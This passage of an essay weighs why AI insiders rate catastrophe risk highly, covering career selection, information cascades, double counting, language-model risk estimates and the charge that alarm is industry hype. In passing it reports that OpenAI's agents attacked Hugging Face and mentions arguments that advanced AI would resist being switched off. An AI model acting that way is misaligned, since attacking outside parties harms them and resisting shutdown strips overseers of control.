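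This test is weaker than it could have been. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, complaining that the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions. McCluskey also did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. If the AI specialists had little technical knowledge to pass on, their failure to persuade anybody is little evidence of what staff at frontier laboratories know.

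Astral Codex Ten found that the two groups gave similar forecasts where past data were plentiful, as with global warming or declarations of health emergencies. The selection model predicts this, because plentiful data reduce the disagreement that selection acts on. The biology forecasts are harder to interpret. Specialists and superforecasters gave fairly similar estimates for particular routes to a pandemic, such as laboratory escapes and biological weapons, but their estimates for extinction differed 84-fold. Williams suggests that participants may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for each route, or that the specialists had other routes in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen.

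### People who joined for other reasons

Selection explains the views of safety specialists much better than those of AI researchers in general. Most people who publish on machine learning probably chose it because they found it interesting, useful or well paid. Few of the UCL respondents named existential risk as their main worry. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers who had thought little about the subject gave the same 5% median as everyone else.

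A minority of committed worriers also cannot move the median very far. Suppose the most worried tenth of AI researchers all joined the field because of their worry. Without them, the median would be the answer now at the 45th percentile. If the log-odds of the answers have a standard deviation of 2, the median would fall only from 5% to about 4%. The mean would fall much more, because very high answers contribute a lot to it.

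Selection may lower estimates of catastrophe risk at the frontier laboratories. Kestin and Soares note that career selection could bias AI researchers towards seeing less danger, and someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone has a reason not to help build it. Some worried people refuse to join these companies, and others resign. But some safety researchers join because they are worried. One summit attendee complained that most AI safety fellowships act as internship programmes for the laboratories.

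Laboratories could also end up with worried staff even if they don't favour worried applicants. People who expect AI to advance quickly have more reason to work at a company trying to make that happen, and the LEAP experts thought catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. A laboratory that attracts believers in rapid progress may therefore also attract people with high risk estimates. The existing surveys don't show whether this effect outweighs the loss of worried people who refuse to help build AI.

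### Did nuclear engineering attract the calm?

Selection could have affected the older experts as well. A student who thought reactors were likely to melt down had a good reason to choose another career, so nuclear engineering may have attracted mostly people who were already confident that reactors were safe. In the model, suppose that two professions recruit from populations whose risk estimates have the same median of 1% and the same standard deviation of 2 in log-odds. Each extra unit of log-odds multiplies a person's chance of joining the first profession by 1.65 and divides their chance of joining the second by 1.65. The median estimate is then 7% in the first profession and 0.14% in the second, a fiftyfold difference, even though the two technologies are equally dangerous and everyone has seen the same evidence.

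AI insiders may therefore be more alarmed than nuclear engineers partly because the insiders joined their field out of concern about a danger, while the engineers joined theirs because they saw little danger in it. The nuclear specialists in the tournament were forecasting war, and some may have entered the field to prevent one. The Forecasting Research Institute quotes one team of forecasters who observed that arms control campaigners had done most of the research on nuclear winter, the global cooling that might follow a nuclear war. The team found it hard to tell whether frightening models had led these researchers to campaign or the reverse.

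There is little direct evidence on whether confident people were more likely to become reactor engineers. Barke and Jenkins-Smith found lower concern in private laboratories, but employers and colleagues could have reduced people's concern after they were hired. The psychology studies that made the gap between experts and the public famous measured what experts thought at the time of the study, not before their training. The profession's early estimate of accident risk was probably much too low, which is consistent with it having attracted confident people. But worried engineers would also have underestimated the risk if they had overlooked the same causes of accidents.

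## The spread of beliefs within research communities

AI researchers who were not worried when they joined the field may have become worried through social contagion, deferring to worried colleagues without seeing any new evidence. If that explains the insiders' alarm, the concern of a thousand researchers may be little better evidence of danger than the views of the few people they deferred to.

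Beliefs also spread when people learn from one another. Suppose a researcher shows a colleague an argument that advanced AI would resist being switched off, and the colleague checks it and becomes worried. The colleague has learned a reason to worry, which doesn't happen if the colleague becomes worried only because the researcher seems clever and frightened. An outsider who sees two worried people cannot tell which of these happened. The two may also have reacted separately to the same news. Devenow and Welch (1996) make this point about investors, who may all buy the same shares because they received the same information, without copying one another.

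### How rational people can agree on an error

People who see one another's decisions, but not the evidence behind them, can all settle on a mistake even if each reasons perfectly. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how this can happen through informational cascades, in which it is best for a person to follow those who decided before them, whatever their own evidence suggests.

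Suppose researchers decide one after another whether to sign a letter warning about AI. Before anyone considers the evidence, the danger has a 50% chance of being real. Each researcher has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time, and can see who has signed or refused so far. The first researcher follows their own evidence, so the second can work out which way it pointed. The second makes the same choice if their own evidence agrees, and tosses a coin if it conflicts, because the two pieces cancel out.

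If the first two researchers have signed, the first one's evidence certainly pointed to danger, and the second one's probably did. The third researcher should therefore sign too, even if their own evidence suggests that AI is safe. This means the fourth researcher learns nothing from the third signature and faces the same choice, as does everyone after them.

There is a 79% chance that a cascade will have started by the time the third researcher decides. If *p* is the chance that one person's evidence points the right way, the chance that the eventual cascade is correct is

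*p*(*p* + 1) / (2(1 − *p* + *p*²))

If each researcher's own evidence points to the right answer 70% of the time (*p* = 0.7), the group settles on the right answer about 75% of the time. A letter with a thousand signatures would then be only slightly more reliable than one person's evidence. If the researchers had shared their evidence instead of only their conclusions, a large group would almost certainly have reached the right answer.

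*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives a starker example. A hundred people choose between two restaurants, and restaurant A starts with a 51% chance of being better. Ninety-nine of them have private evidence in favour of B, but the one whose evidence favours A chooses first. The second person infers the first person's evidence from that choice. It cancels out their own, so they go by the initial odds and choose A. Everyone else follows, although the combined evidence makes it practically certain that B is better.

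Prominent people make information cascades worse. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) points out that if everyone knows the first person is slightly better informed, the second will defer at once, and the whole group will rely on one person's evidence. Voting in reverse order of seniority, as judges did in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, reduces this danger. In AI safety, some of the first people to speak out were also among the most alarmed. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many of today's leading safety researchers say the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, shaped their decision to join the field.

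However, cascades explain yes-or-no decisions better than they explain probabilities. Signing a statement doesn't show how strong a person's evidence was, whereas moving from 5% to 6% shows a little of it. According to the 2021 review, cascades do not form if every small difference in people's evidence affects what they do. The problem returns when people round their estimates. If everyone in a department says 5%, a researcher whose own evidence points to 6% may also say 5%, and their colleagues won't learn about that evidence.

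Cascades should also be easy to break, because everyone in one knows that it rests on little evidence. The unchanged AI Impacts median therefore doesn't look like the product of a cascade. If rounding doesn't explain it, social pressure might. According to the 1992 paper, when people punish dissent or simply like to conform, their agreement survives small shocks.

### Counting one argument five times

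People who hear the same evidence from several colleagues may count it more than once. Suppose an observer and five colleagues all give catastrophe a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19. The colleagues then read the same argument and each move to 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, multiplying their odds by 4.75. This multiplier is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false.

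The observer has not read the argument and knows only that the colleagues now say 20%. If the observer thinks that *n* of them found separate evidence of the same strength, the observer's new odds are

(1/19) × 4.75ⁿ

| Colleagues treated as independent | Observer's new estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 54% |
| 3 | 85% |
| 4 | 96% |
| 5 | 99% |

All five people read the same argument, so an observer should count it once and put the risk of catastrophe at 20%. An observer who doesn't realise this will count it five times and become almost certain of catastrophe, even though nobody they have spoken to thinks it likely.

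Few people multiply odds like this. Those who average the estimates they hear cannot end up above the highest one, but they can still give a shared source too much weight. If five colleagues repeat one person's estimate of 20% and two others independently arrive at 1%, the seven answers average 14.6%, while the three separate estimates average 7.3%.

*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) found that many people make the averaging mistake even when they know exactly how the information overlaps. Participants earned money for accurately guessing the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each produced a noisy estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw A's estimate and three averages (of A and B, A and C, and A and D), from which they could work out the original four.

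In one task the true number was 4,698, but A's estimate was only 1,608. The four original estimates averaged 4,810, while the four messages that the second group saw averaged 3,209, because A's low figure affected all of them. Most people in that group either corrected fully for the overlap or hardly corrected at all. The mistake nearly disappeared when there were only two messages, or when participants saw both versions of the problem and could notice the difference.

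Repetition may make people more confident in a claim even when the shared source is named. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, gave 240 people online articles about Japan's economy. One group read one article predicting improvement and one predicting the opposite, while others read four optimistic articles and one pessimistic one. Compared with the first group, readers of four optimistic articles were 15 points more confident of improvement, on a 100-point scale, when those articles cited four different experts, and 13 points more confident when all four cited the same expert.

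The readers had generally noticed which experts the articles cited. They might have assumed that four journalists would not all quote an unreliable expert, but the result was similar with student essays, whose writers could not have checked the claims. The effect also remained when people were asked to identify the sources before giving their judgment. None of these experiments tested AI researchers, who may be better at this kind of reasoning. But researchers are rarely told which of their colleagues' opinions came from the same blog post.

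### Money, forums and courses

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jazwinska and colleagues, 2024) identifies four channels through which opinions could spread in the AI safety community: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. It describes a hypothetical computer science student who joins a campus group, reads the same books and forums as its other members, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on those forums.

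Money helped the community grow. In 2022 it received large grants from the FTX Future Fund, which was connected to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange and shut down after the exchange went bankrupt. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, an interview with Hendrix (2024), Shazeda Ahmed says that some of the money paid for computer science professors to take time off teaching, and that the professors saw it as an ordinary grant. Ahmed had wondered whether the community would dissolve within a year, but found it bigger than ever in 2024.

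Funding is still concentrated. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, Transformer's own main funder, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of transformative AI. A small circle of donors pays for many of the courses that train safety researchers, and many of those researchers live, work and socialise together in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. METR, whose assessments provide much of the public evidence about the laboratories' unreleased models, began as a project of another safety organisation. Its founder and several of its researchers came from frontier laboratories. If a laboratory, an outside evaluator and a donor all call the risk serious, their opinions are not fully independent.

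But these accounts show only that beliefs could have spread this way. Neither includes estimates of risk from the same people before and after they joined a forum or accepted a grant. People also encounter arguments and experimental results in the same forums and courses, and may have learned from them.

### Whose opinions do people borrow?

Some members of the community have themselves worried about double counting. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that people treat one another's forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive as independent when all of them go back to perhaps ten people, which would make everyone overconfident. Clarke added that discussions of the probability of doom could also benefit if people were more open about whose views they defer to.

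Clarke also helped to run a survey on the question. In October 2022, 91 users of two web forums popular with safety researchers ranked the three people whose views on timing they relied on most. The most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who later helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Each came up at least twice as often as anyone else. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky. The organisers grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because they thought the three relied on similar assumptions, so there may be fewer independent sources than names.

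This fits Clarke's suspicion, but the respondents were volunteers, and people can adopt someone's date for powerful AI without adopting their view of the danger. Answers from respondents who named themselves as the source of their views are also hard to interpret. One forum user admitted that even opinions that felt like their own were heavily influenced by the dates Cotra and Kokotajlo had given.

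People may also adjust the probabilities they state to suit their audience. One respondent to the 2020 survey of safety and governance researchers recalled feeling uneasy about giving 65% to things they expected reputable colleagues to put at only 10%. The respondent gave their real answers, but was afraid of making themselves or the community look a bit weird. On two other occasions, after talking to people who might be put off by high numbers, they noticed they had given unusually low probabilities of powerful AI arriving within ten years.

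Social pressure can also push estimates up. Rob Bensinger suggested that some respondents to the 2021 survey may have given higher figures because they knew he worked at MIRI and that he thought the risk was high. If people mostly understated their fears in public, anonymous surveys should produce higher numbers than signed statements. The 2021 survey did give higher numbers than most individuals had published, but three earlier anonymous surveys gave lower numbers than the 2021 one. There is no clear sign that social pressure raises the community's estimates overall.

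### Language models and published estimates

Language models are an unusually clear example of agreement without independent judgment. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question about extinction or similar disempowerment, five times at each available reasoning setting. The table compares the models' answers at default settings with the answers researchers gave to the same question in 2023.

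| | AI researchers (1,321) | Language models (241) |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 10.0% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| Standard deviation | 23.0 points | 4.6 points |

Researchers disagree far more than the models' answers suggest. Ten models would probably all give answers fairly close to 10%, which might lead someone to conclude that the matter was settled. Kauk thinks these answers are probably not independent judgments and may reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by how developers align the models. The models mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like in 18% of their explanations.

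Copying may not fully explain the models' estimates, because more expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher ones. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. But newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, although their estimates were closer together. Kauk suggests testing whether the answers change when developers leave published estimates out of the training data.

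Nobody can run that test on people, and some of the researchers may have been repeating a published number too. AI Impacts had reported a median of 5% in earlier surveys, and its 2023 invitation linked to them, so a respondent with no firm opinion could have remembered the figure or looked it up. That might help explain why people who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone else, but it doesn't explain where the 5% originally came from.

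### Does contagion fit the pattern of answers?

If opinions spread by contagion, people in the same group should come to agree, while groups with little contact should continue to differ. In Bensinger's survey, the five respondents who said they worked at MIRI gave a median of 70% on the question about AI systems that do not do what their deployers wanted, compared with 26% among those at OpenAI. These samples are very small, and the same gap would appear if people tended to work where others already shared their views.

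The evidence for agreement within groups is weaker. The middle 90% of AI researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%, which makes it unlikely that one belief has spread through the whole profession. AI researchers don't form a single social circle, so beliefs could still spread strongly within parts of the field. But even the safety specialists in Bensinger's survey, who came from a handful of organisations, disagreed widely.

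When beliefs spread within a group, the median estimate of risk can rise while the mean stays the same. In the DeGroot model, which sociologists often use, people repeatedly move towards a weighted average of the opinions around them. Suppose nine researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 1% and one puts it at 50%, so that the median is 1% and the mean is 5.9%. If they all give one another's opinions equal weight, everyone ends up at 5.9%. The mean has not changed, but the median has risen nearly sixfold because one estimate was so far above the others. If they averaged log-odds instead of probabilities, they would settle at only 1.6%.

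Averaging opinions also brings the mean and the median together. In the AI Impacts survey the mean was still more than three times the median, so researchers can't have come close to fully averaging their opinions. For contagion to raise the mean as well as the median, worried people have to persuade others more than others persuade them, or people have to count shared arguments more than once.

Influence could just as easily lead people to dismiss the risk. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed the people working on existential risk as "very fringe". A young academic who hears only contempt for the idea may dismiss it without examining any of the arguments. Calm may have spread among early nuclear experts in the same way. Social influence can therefore explain why a group is too sure of its opinion,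 but not why AI insiders became alarmed while reactor engineers stayed calm. That difference depends on who spoke first, whom people trusted and what the evidence was.

### Separating influence from shared evidence

Surveys that question different people each time cannot show how an individual's opinion changed. A better study would ask the same several hundred AI researchers every few months how high they rate the risk, whose opinions they have heard and what they have read. If estimates rose everywhere at once after an event like the Hugging Face attack, shared evidence would be the more likely cause. Influence would be more likely if estimates rose first among a few prominent people and then among their contacts, but not among equally well-informed researchers elsewhere. The study would have to begin before the researchers met, because people also choose friends who already agree with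 them.

A training programme could get a clearer answer by randomly assigning participants to discussion groups led by worried or unworried researchers, then asking for their estimates a year later. The Harvard audience became more worried after an hour of argument, but nobody knows whether the arguments or the speaker's confidence persuaded them. To separate the two, experimenters could give some researchers only a respected colleague's estimate, others only the colleague's argument with no name or number, and a third group both. If researchers changed their views as much after seeing only the estimate as after reading only the argument, they would be deferring to the colleague.

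Such a study could also check whether people double-count evidence by varying how many people appear to share an opinion while keeping the underlying evidence the same. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) takes a related approach. It varies the conditions under which people learn from one another and tests whether the results match careful reasoning or a failure to account for repeated information.

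A cheaper improvement would be for existing surveys to ask respondents for two estimates, one based on their own reasoning and one that takes other people's opinions into account. If the second estimates were much closer together than the first, deference would account for some of the agreement. Anyone combining the researchers' opinions could then use the first estimates, though these would still not be independent if the respondents had all learned from the same few arguments.

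## Alarm as industry hype

Critics say insiders raise the alarm because it sells AI. They have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or hyping its products as "so good that they're bad", according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026).

Hype could explain why AI insiders sound alarmed when nuclear engineers sounded calm. The abilities people fear in AI are much the same as the ones that make it valuable. A system able to outwit humanity could also do a great deal of paid work, so a company that warns of the danger also promotes its product. Reactor builders had no such reason to advertise the chance of a meltdown, because a plant that might melt down produces no more electricity than one that can't.

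The accusation that alarm is industry hype can mean three things. Leaders may state fears they do not hold. They may hold the fears but publicise them for profit. Or the press and investors may amplify sincere fears that happen to suit the industry. Only invented fears would make the insiders' estimates worthless, because someone who publicises a 10% estimate for profit may still believe it and may be right.

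### What alarm could buy

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and presents them as dangers. Someone who warns that a social network can control its users' minds, for example, is accepting what the company tells advertisers. Vinsel was mostly writing about journalists and academics, who gain readers and grants this way but can still be sincere.

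The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a similar argument about AI in *The AI Con* (2025). They argue that people who predict doom and those who predict utopia both exaggerate what the technology can do. Such exaggeration could help a company raise money, since almost any share price looks cheap if investors believe the company may soon build something more capable than humanity.

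Alarm about the future might also draw attention away from present harms. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team until 2020, made this argument with Bender and two other researchers in 2023, pointing to exploited workers and the mass copying of people's data. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, argues that stories about superhuman machines distract regulators from a few companies' control of the data and computing power behind AI.

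Ordinary readers do not seem so easily distracted from AI's immediate harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the US and the UK. Reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which still worried them more than catastrophe did. But the experiments did not test legislators, who have limited time for hearings and bills.

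In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction to encourage rules that would burden their rivals. He said they would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger.

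### What the hype claim predicts

If leaders invent their fears for money, alarm should rise with a person's financial stake and weaken in private or anonymous settings. If they are sincere but speak up because it benefits them, they should sound just as alarmed in private but avoid proposing anything that would require them to give up much. If other people amplify the warnings, similar warnings should get very different amounts of attention depending on the audience's mood.

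The prediction about costly proposals is hard to test because the laboratories may be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing whatever the others do, although all would prefer that none raced. A sincere leader might then refuse to slow down alone, as a cynical one would.

The evidence on financial stakes mostly counts against the claim that insiders invent their fears. University researchers, few of whom can own many shares in a frontier laboratory, gave the same median estimate as industry researchers, 5%. The answers were also anonymous, so they would do little to promote a company. However, *Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, as writing that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff usually own more shares, so we would expect this pattern if the alarm were hype. But they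 also see more confidential evidence and may have joined because they were worried. Marks was also giving an impression, not survey results.

Some private messages have become public too. Court filings in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI include a May 2015 email in which Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that someone other than Google should do it first. In 2017 Ilya Sutskever, another founder, wrote that OpenAI's goal was partly to avoid a dictatorship built on AI. OpenAI had no product to promote in 2015, but Altman wanted support from Musk, a rich man known to fear AI, so he still had reason to impress him.

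More recently, staff seem to have become more alarmed in private than their companies are in public. VandeHei and Allen (2026) say in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI think the strongest models they have built in-house are now too dangerous to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. If the companies were feigning alarm for outsiders, their staff should be less worried than the companies claim to be.

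### The extinction statement of 2023

In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published a letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* reports that the leaders of all the major AI companies supported the statement, but only Musk among them supported the pause.

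Leaders would behave this way if they publicised their fears only when they had little to lose by it. The pause would have stopped their main work for half a year, while the extinction statement asked for no restrictions. Musk's signature on the pause letter also fits, because he announced his own AI company that July and would have gained from a pause that held back its competitors. In June, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI Act.

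Company leaders could also have had honest doubts about the pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive argues that slowing down in 2023 made little sense because researchers could have learned little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. The argument is coherent, though convenient for someone who was selling those models. The professors Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed both documents, so people without AI companies to promote also feared extinction.

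### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison (2026) later counted 1,324 signatures. The signers, who included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

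Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the open letter did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, so their staff took little risk by signing it.

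More than a thousand people at competing companies are unlikely to have all been pretending to be worried, but the letter they signed is weak evidence of how worried they were. It concerned AI that automates AI research, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% could reasonably want governments to be able to slow that down. The signers also asked for so little that the letter doesn't show whether they would accept a slowdown that hurt their own company.

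### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon researched how to train AI models for three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. When he resigned in early September 2026, he wrote on X that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought OpenAI's staff did not grasp what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were locked in a race. He called on other researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down.

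Coxon also anticipated the accusation of hype, writing, "This is not a marketing stunt." Anthropic's employees must stay six months before they own any of their shares, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left two months short of that. Someone trying to profit from a higher Anthropic share price would have waited. Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had just accused OpenAI of acting irresponsibly.

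Other people who warn about AI have also risked money. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected refusing to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. Such sacrifices are good evidence of sincerity but poor evidence that the person is right, since people have given up far more for false beliefs.

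Several researchers then publicly gave their own estimates. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. In a video that the non-profit Palisade Research collected, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave extinction at least a 10% chance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential safety paper with Amodei in 2016, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

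Hubinger and Nanda still worked for companies that could gain from seeming powerful. But Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence doesn't help its reputation for being careful. These statements don't show what the typical laboratory employee thinks, because a colleague who puts the risk at 0.1% has little reason to record a video about it.

Coxon's post, which had more than 115 million views within days, is the best evidence for amplification. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares it with two earlier resignations. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, drew about one million. All three were insiders with broadly similar messages, and Leike was far more senior than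 Coxon.

New evidence accounts for some of the difference, since the Hugging Face attack came between Sharma's warning and Coxon's. The public had also turned against the industry for other reasons. In polls Lichtenberg cites, at least 71% of people opposed a data centre in their area, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. Lichtenberg suggests that Coxon's post set off an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so outsiders can't judge whether Coxon is right by the size of his audience.

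But this amplification did not serve the industry's interests. The audience was already angry with AI companies, and politicians responded with calls for a treaty and a ban. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that AI leaders were becoming a political liability in Washington. Fear of AI may have helped companies attract attention in 2023, but by the autumn of 2026 it was adding to a backlash against them.

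### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

In an essay on 12 September, a few days after Coxon's post, Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. The essay proposed that outside evaluators work inside each laboratory with access similar to an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei expected coordinated pacing to give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

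Amodei went further on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The essay outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block dangerous training or releases. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic would start with a voluntary 14-day wait, and it delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Amodei still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable".

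The mathematician Olle Häggström was scornful of the voluntary 14-day wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he imagines that self-improving AI needs six more generations to reach a dangerous level. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add at most 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait. The proposed law would add at most 360 to 540 days. In September, Amodei had written that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, so the law might provide roughly the minimum delay he thinks useful, while the voluntary wait would provide less than a quarter of it. The forecaster Eli Lifland, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), thinks many years of slowdown are necessary and wants a pause as soon as possible.

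David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, objects from the opposite direction. He calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes its own regulation to its advantage. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but makers of small custom models cannot. If compliance costs $20 million a year, for example, it takes 0.1% of revenue at a company that brings in $20 billion but 40% at one that brings in $50 million.

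Anthropic's earlier framework would have exempted the smaller company. According to Quartz, the version published in June covered only developers that had more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending, and that had trained a model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. On 30 November Sacks attacked that computing threshold, which is about 100 times below the figure for leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. A law that kept the financial thresholds would exempt small start-ups, but a developer with revenue just above $500 million would still pay 4% in the example, or 40 times the giant's share. The rules could therefore protect the largest laboratories from middle-sized rivals.

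Other proposals would hurt Anthropic's competitors and barely affect Anthropic. Willison notes that Amodei has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a rival's better model. Anthropic also did not sign a letter supporting open-weights models, which anyone can download, though it says it has never advocated banning them.

The waiting period, by contrast, would most restrict the companies with the strongest models. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to improve AI. A compulsory wait would slow that plan, but it would also slow the rivals, and a company near the front has less to fear from a rule that holds everyone back equally.

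Sacks proposed a test of the laboratories' sincerity in September, when he told them to slow down and stop asking for anything in return (Constantin 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked for both OpenAI and DeepMind, agrees that they could "just slow down" and says they exaggerate how much depends on coordination. The prisoner's dilemma is a reason for a company not to stop completely while its rivals continue, but it is a weaker reason to make only very small sacrifices, and it doesn't explain why a company would oppose rules that bind everyone. Axios reports that the New York legislator Alex Bores accuses OpenAI of opposing such rules, citing its efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states.

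### The restricted release of Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, and it restricted access to the model. Calling a product too dangerous for general release is good publicity, and critics had seen a similar case before. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

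The warning about Mythos was easier to check than most, since software companies can confirm whether a flaw exists. It also hurt Anthropic. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the announcement prompted the Trump administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper. Within a few months, Anthropic had to suspend two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. Anthropic may not have foreseen this, so the harm does not prove that its motives were pure, but it shows that raising alarm is a risky way to advertise.

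### What a securities filing can prove

Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market in November. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus, the document that describes it to investors, warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This warning might look like an admission made under legal obligation, or like an unusually bold attempt to use fear as marketing.

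An extinction warning in a company's prospectus is weak evidence of either hype or real worry, because US securities law gives companies a reason to disclose every risk. Investors who lose money can sue if the prospectus left out something important, but rarely if it mentioned a danger that never arrived. A company sued over an omission has almost no defence. Suppose a company whose leaders put the chance of extinction at 10% would certainly mention it, and one whose leaders put it at one in a million would mention it 90% of the time on their lawyers' advice. The likelihood ratio favouring worried leaders is then 1/0.9, or about 1.1. A reader who began with even odds between the two kinds of company should end up only 53% confident that the leaders are worried.

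The length of the warnings is not much more informative. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. But the filing of Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, had 50,400.

The tone may be better evidence, since lawyers leave companies some choice about it. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. If alarm attracts investors, a company would probably emphasize the danger in its prospectus. However, Mowshowitz is very worried about AI himself and might find any company's account too mild.

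Share prices give mixed evidence on whether alarm benefits AI companies financially. AI stocks fell after the leaders' September calls for a slowdown, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. But Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on 30 November, when Amodei published the second essay. Investors may dislike a real slowdown but not mind a 14-day wait, though the two price movements could have many other causes.

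Altman said in September that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's listing. Nolan had reported days earlier that the listing was already slipping towards the next year, so the delay may have been less of a sacrifice than it sounds.

### Which version survives

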